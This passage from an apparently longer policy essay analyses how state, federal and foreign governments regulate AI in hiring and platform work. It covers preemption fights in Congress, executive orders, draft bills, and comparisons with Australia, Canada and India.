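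States agree less on human review. Colorado offers it on request after an adverse decision, and California requires it before some dismissals, but Connecticut and Illinois have no comparable general right. States disagree even more about discrimination, since Texas punishes only intentional discrimination and Illinois also prohibits discriminatory effects. None of the states in the table has adopted New York City's independent audits. Legislators may have learned from the city's poor results, but they also had a simpler reason to avoid audits, which cost employers more than notices do.

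The common rule is therefore weaker than Colorado's first act but stronger than what most of these states had before 2024, when few required any notice. This looks more like a compromise on the cheapest duty than a race to the bottom. In a race to the bottom, states would be expected to drop notice too. The compromise may not last. Javier Mabrey, a Colorado representative who voted for the replacement, called it nowhere near enough. He has promised to make the legislature debate it again and wants people to be able to sue on their own behalf.

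## What national governments can change, in the United States and elsewhere

States can settle on a notice rule only while Congress leaves the subject to them. A national law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter but not laxer, or a ceiling, which stops them from being stricter. The federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour since 2009, is a floor, and about thirty states require more. The federal law on employee benefits is closer to a ceiling because it overrides most state laws on employers' benefit plans, which lets a national company run the same plan in every state.

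### What a floor, a ceiling and silence do to the incentives

A federal floor can do some good even if states still race down to it. In the first version of the two-state game described earlier, protection is worth 4 and the business at stake is worth 5, so without a federal law both states choose to be lax and get 0. Suppose Congress sets a floor that provides protection worth 3. The states can then compete only over the remaining 1. If business moves in proportion to the gap between their rules, a state that drops to the floor takes business worth 1.25 from its stricter neighbor. That is more than the 1 in protection it gives up, so both states drop to the floor, but each gets 3 instead of 0.

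A ceiling stops California from passing a rule that firms might extend to Nevada or that Nevada's legislators might copy. If Congress doesn't replace the state rules with national protection, both states get 0 immediately, even in the version of the game where little business would move and both states would have stayed strict.

| What Congress does | Race to the bottom | Spread of strict rules |
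|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Possible | Possible |
| Sets a floor | Possible, but only down to the floor | Possible above the floor |
| Sets a national standard as a ceiling | Little room, if the standard binds firms everywhere | Stops at the ceiling |
| Bars state rules without a national standard | No state has a rule left to weaken | Impossible |

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Republicans in Congress tried the last of these options in 2025. Their proposed ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including hiring software. Sponsors cut the period to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters then tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, but lawmakers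 dropped that too, according to *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order gave instructions to federal agencies. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws while they receive the money.

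The funding conditions could work like a platform's threat to leave. A state might soften its law to protect a grant even if the federal government never withholds one, and a researcher who looked only at departing firms would miss why the law changed.

The order also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws, and listed subjects the bill should exempt, including child safety and states' own use of AI. Employment isn't on the list, though the order allows additions.

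The White House published the resulting proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. It says states should not regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Common Dreams). According to Government Technology, it would also stop states from unduly burdening people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI.

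That second limit could matter more to workers. In most states, an employer may lawfully dismiss someone for a poor productivity rating that a manager wrote. If software wrote the rating, California's SB 947 may require a human check, and an employer could argue that the check burdens a lawful activity only because it involves AI. Congress would have to define "undue" or leave the courts to decide whether the burden qualifies.

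In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override the parts of a state act like Colorado's that conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By late November, none of these efforts had produced a federal statute.

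### Why the line between development and use matters

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The laws states would keep include rules on how people deploy and use AI, as well as general labor and civil rights laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

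For employers, the draft is a far milder limit on state rules than the moratorium. Illinois could still require notice to applicants, and California could still require a human check before a dismissal. The draft would mostly block rules about how vendors build their tools, which are the rules most likely to spread nationwide.

The line is harder to draw for a vendor's hiring tool than for a notice. The draft's definition of development, quoted by the legal scholar Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is fit for release. Suppose a vendor adapts a general language model to score résumés, using a client's past hiring decisions. The client starts using the scorer in March, and the vendor retrains it every month on new decisions. The March version was clearly in development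 until the client started using it. Each later version could count as a new model in development or as maintenance of a product already in use. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that many systems keep changing in this way after release.

Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't save a training rule by rewriting it as a rule about which tools employers may use. He thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's SB 26-189 and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

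His prediction about Colorado seems too sweeping for the parts that bind employers. An employer can tell an applicant about a scorer, explain a rejection and have a person review it without anyone changing the model. The duties on vendors are more exposed. Applied to some actual and possible rules, the draft's wording suggests roughly this:

| Rule | What a firm would have to change | Likely result under the June draft |
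|---|---|---|
| Illinois's notice to applicants | The employer's paperwork | Survives |
| California's human check before dismissal | The employer's procedure | Survives |
| New York City's bias audit, which no tool has to pass | Testing before use, but not the model | Probably survives |
| A rule that a tool's impact ratio must reach 0.8 | Often the model itself | Uncertain |
| A rule on which data a vendor may train on | The model itself | Falls |

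The fourth row is a hypothetical rule. An employer might comply with it by changing the cutoff score or replacing the tool. But if only retraining the tool would work, a court could treat it as a rule about AI development.

The draft also leaves a gap for hiring tools. It would stop states from regulating the development of any AI model, but its own safety duties would apply only to developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. A vendor of a small résumé scorer would face no state rule aimed at how it builds the tool and no new federal rule. Discrimination law would still apply, so the draft probably wouldn't end claims like Mobley's against Workday.

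Preemption can also spread a state's rule nationwide. Bullock notes that some of the draft's safety provisions copy California's law on frontier models almost word for word. The draft's section on layoffs resembles Connecticut's new law. It would require employers to say in their 60-day notices when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and to estimate its share of the job losses.

### The arguments over preemption

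The best argument for a national standard is the cost of differing state laws to small vendors. In the earlier example, a vendor with a hundred clients could pay for a separate version for one state by charging each client $2,500 a year. A new vendor with ten clients would have to charge each $25,000, and might leave the state instead. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* describes the growing set of state laws as confusing, contradictory and costly. Adding a notice in four states is a nuisance for a large employer, but it hardly justifies overriding all four states' laws.

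Supporters can also answer the democratic complaint about California's reach, since a federal rule would come from a legislature that everyone elects.

Opponents reply that Congress rarely acts, so a ceiling may leave a subject without any rule for years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, which he called a generational mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the White House's broader plan conflicts with laws in both Republican and Democratic states.

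The record on workplace AI supports the opponents on timing, since states passed every rule discussed so far while Congress passed none. States also corrected some of their own mistakes. But the record doesn't show that fifty versions of a vendor rule would be better than one. A federal floor for notice and explanation, combined with one national standard for testing hiring tools, would address much of what each side complains about, but none of the main federal bills proposes this combination.

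### Where the federal debate stood in December 2026

Trahan and Obernolte replaced their draft in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the act would bar new state duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The act would leave state rules on deployers and users in place, so New York City's audit law, which binds employers and employment agencies, should be safe. If a state required vendors to commission bias audits, it might face a dispute over whether the ban on new auditing duties covers all audits or only those about catastrophic risk. The summary says the clause targets state laws on frontier safety, which favors the narrower reading.

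In October, Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Although the bill was about the safety of advanced models, imprecise wording on preemption could accidentally override a state's hiring rule.

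Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary of her bill that calls for "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". That would be hard to decide for hiring, where one state might require an audit and another a human review.

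President Trump can still veto a federal floor, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties, and the election made that support even more necessary. Congress will most likely pass neither a floor nor preemption for workplace AI in the next two years, which would leave employers dealing with state rules.

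### Australia's national standards and New South Wales's exception

Australia's national government regulates most private employment, partly because every state except Western Australia handed over that power. Until recently the system gave little protection to gig workers classed as contractors. The Closing Loopholes No. 2 Act of 2024 let the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, set minimum standards for "employee-like" platform workers. It also allowed people who had worked regularly on a platform for six months to challenge an unfair deactivation. California's legislators removed that protection from SB 947.

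The platforms supported some national regulation. In 2022, two years before the act, Uber signed a statement with the Transport Workers' Union supporting national minimum standards for the industry. In November 2025, Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed with the union on minimum pay of at least A$31.30 an hour and asked the commission to approve it. A platform that expects some regulation has good reason to prefer one tribunal to six state governments, especially if its rivals must pay the same rates.

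At least three delivery platforms have left Australia, and none of them moved its deliveries to a laxer state. Foodora closed its Australian business in 2018 while facing legal action over how it classified couriers. Deliveroo left in 2022, before the new act existed, and blamed strong competition and the cost of reaching profitability. Menulog closed in November 2025, the same month as the pay agreement, so future labor costs may have played some part, but it had also been losing ground to Uber Eats and DoorDash.

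Australia's national law still leaves workplace safety to the states, and New South Wales has amended its Work Health and Safety Act to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI and online platforms. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must make sure, as far as reasonably practicable, that it doesn't put people's health at risk. The business must consider, for instance, whether the system creates excessive workloads or unreasonable monitoring. The law also gives union officials some power to inspect the systems. Employer groups opposed that power and argued that the state was breaking away from the model safety law that most of Australia shares.

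A retailer with warehouses in Sydney and Melbourne could lower its software's picking targets in both cities or only in Sydney. Picking targets are easy to set by site, so the retailer seems more likely to lower them only in Sydney. No published study appears to have tested this.

### Canada's provinces

Canada's national government can do much less. Courts have treated employment as mainly a provincial matter since the 1920s, and federal labor law covers only about 6% of workers, in industries such as banking and telecommunications. A federal AI bill that would have regulated high-impact systems, including some used in hiring, died when Parliament closed its session in January 2025.

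Since January 1, 2026, Ontario, acting alone, has required employers with at least 25 employees to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. One sentence satisfies the requirement, which is part of the province's Working for Workers Four Act. The rule doesn't cover jobs done entirely outside Ontario, so a Toronto company advertising a job in its Vancouver office can leave the sentence out.

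Ontario's AI disclosure rule for job advertisements would make a good test of whether such rules spread. British Columbia has required pay ranges in job advertisements since 2023 but has no equivalent AI rule. Researchers could compare the same employer's advertisements in Toronto and Vancouver before and after January 2026, though nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If the AI disclosure appeared in both cities at once, Ontario's rule probably spread. Colorado's experience with pay suggests that many employers would add the disclosure only where they had to. However, they have less reason to hide their use of AI, because a sentence about it reveals less than a salary does.

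The two provinces also set different pay rules for ride-hailing and delivery workers, though neither sets a minimum for waiting time. Since September 2024, British Columbia has required companies to pay 120% of its minimum wage for time spent on a job, plus an allowance for driving. Ontario's Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act, in force since July 2025, requires the ordinary minimum wage.

When Ontario's rule began, the minimum rates for time on a job were C$21.42 an hour in British Columbia and C$17.20 in Ontario. A courier who was on a job for 40 minutes of each hour logged in was guaranteed C$14.28 for that hour in British Columbia and C$11.47 in Ontario, before tips. Uber and DoorDash operate in both provinces under these different rates, which is consistent with split compliance, but without payroll data we can't tell whether Ontario's couriers received any part of British Columbia's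 higher rate.

In Canada, Uber lobbied provincial governments rather than the federal government. In 2021 it proposed that provinces require platforms to fund benefits while workers stayed independent, and the next year it agreed with a large private-sector union to press jointly for changes. The plan resembled California's Proposition 22, but the provinces had no ballot measure that Uber could use to make it law without the legislature.

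### India's two levels of law

India's constitution lets both Parliament and the states legislate on labor. A national law prevails over a conflicting state law unless the president has approved the state's version. Parliament passed the Code on Social Security in 2020, and the government brought it into force in November 2025. It requires platforms to contribute 1% to 2% of turnover to a fund for gig workers, capped at 5% of what they pay those workers.

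Rajasthan didn't wait, and in 2023 it passed the first act of its kind in India, which created a welfare board for platform workers and a fee on each transaction to pay for it. A different party took power that December. The new government kept this strict law but delayed its effect by being slow to make the rules that the act needed.

Karnataka, whose capital is the technology center Bengaluru, passed a stronger act in 2025. It sets a welfare fee of 1% to 5% of each payment to a worker, requires written reasons and 14 days' notice before most dismissals from a platform, and makes companies explain how their automated systems affect working conditions. Bihar and Jharkhand passed platform-worker laws the same year. States with very different governments passed these laws, so fear of losing business didn't stop them.

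Industry groups, including the software association Nasscom, objected to Karnataka's draft partly because it overlapped with the national code. In the American debate, some have also asked for one national rule in place of stricter state rules. There are no clear reports of a ride-hailing or delivery platform leaving Karnataka over the act.

Karnataka backed down on another proposal, which affected office jobs that companies could move to other states. In July 2024, the state's cabinet approved a bill to reserve half of management jobs and 70% of other jobs in private companies for local people. Nasscom warned that companies might relocate, and a minister in neighboring Andhra Pradesh publicly invited them to move there. Karnataka put the bill on hold within days, but it went ahead with the platform rules, which covered drivers whose work couldn't be moved. The quota would have cost companies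 far more than the platform rules, so the two cases aren't a clean comparison.

### How much depends on American institutions

The evidence on corporate charters is the most specific to the United States. Australia and India each charter companies under one national statute, so a company there can't choose which state's corporate law applies to it. Canadian companies can choose between federal and provincial charters, but no province depends on the fees for revenue as Delaware does. Proposition 22 also depended on California's ballot measure system.

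The platforms' behavior varies less. In all four countries, they have mostly stayed in large markets and have lobbied for a common rule from whichever level of government could set one. When an Australian delivery company gave up, it left the whole country. This suggests that the work itself, rather than American law, limits companies' ability to move local services.

The evidence from abroad is much thinner than the evidence from the United States. No published study of Australia, Canada or India compares one state or province with the rest, so there is no equivalent of the Colorado study of job advertisements or the Seattle study of couriers' earnings. Ontario's AI rule and New South Wales's safety duty are too new to have produced much evidence. Most of the foreign evidence concerns gig work, so we can't yet tell whether firms outside the United States behave differently on hiring software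 and remote office jobs, where moving is easiest.
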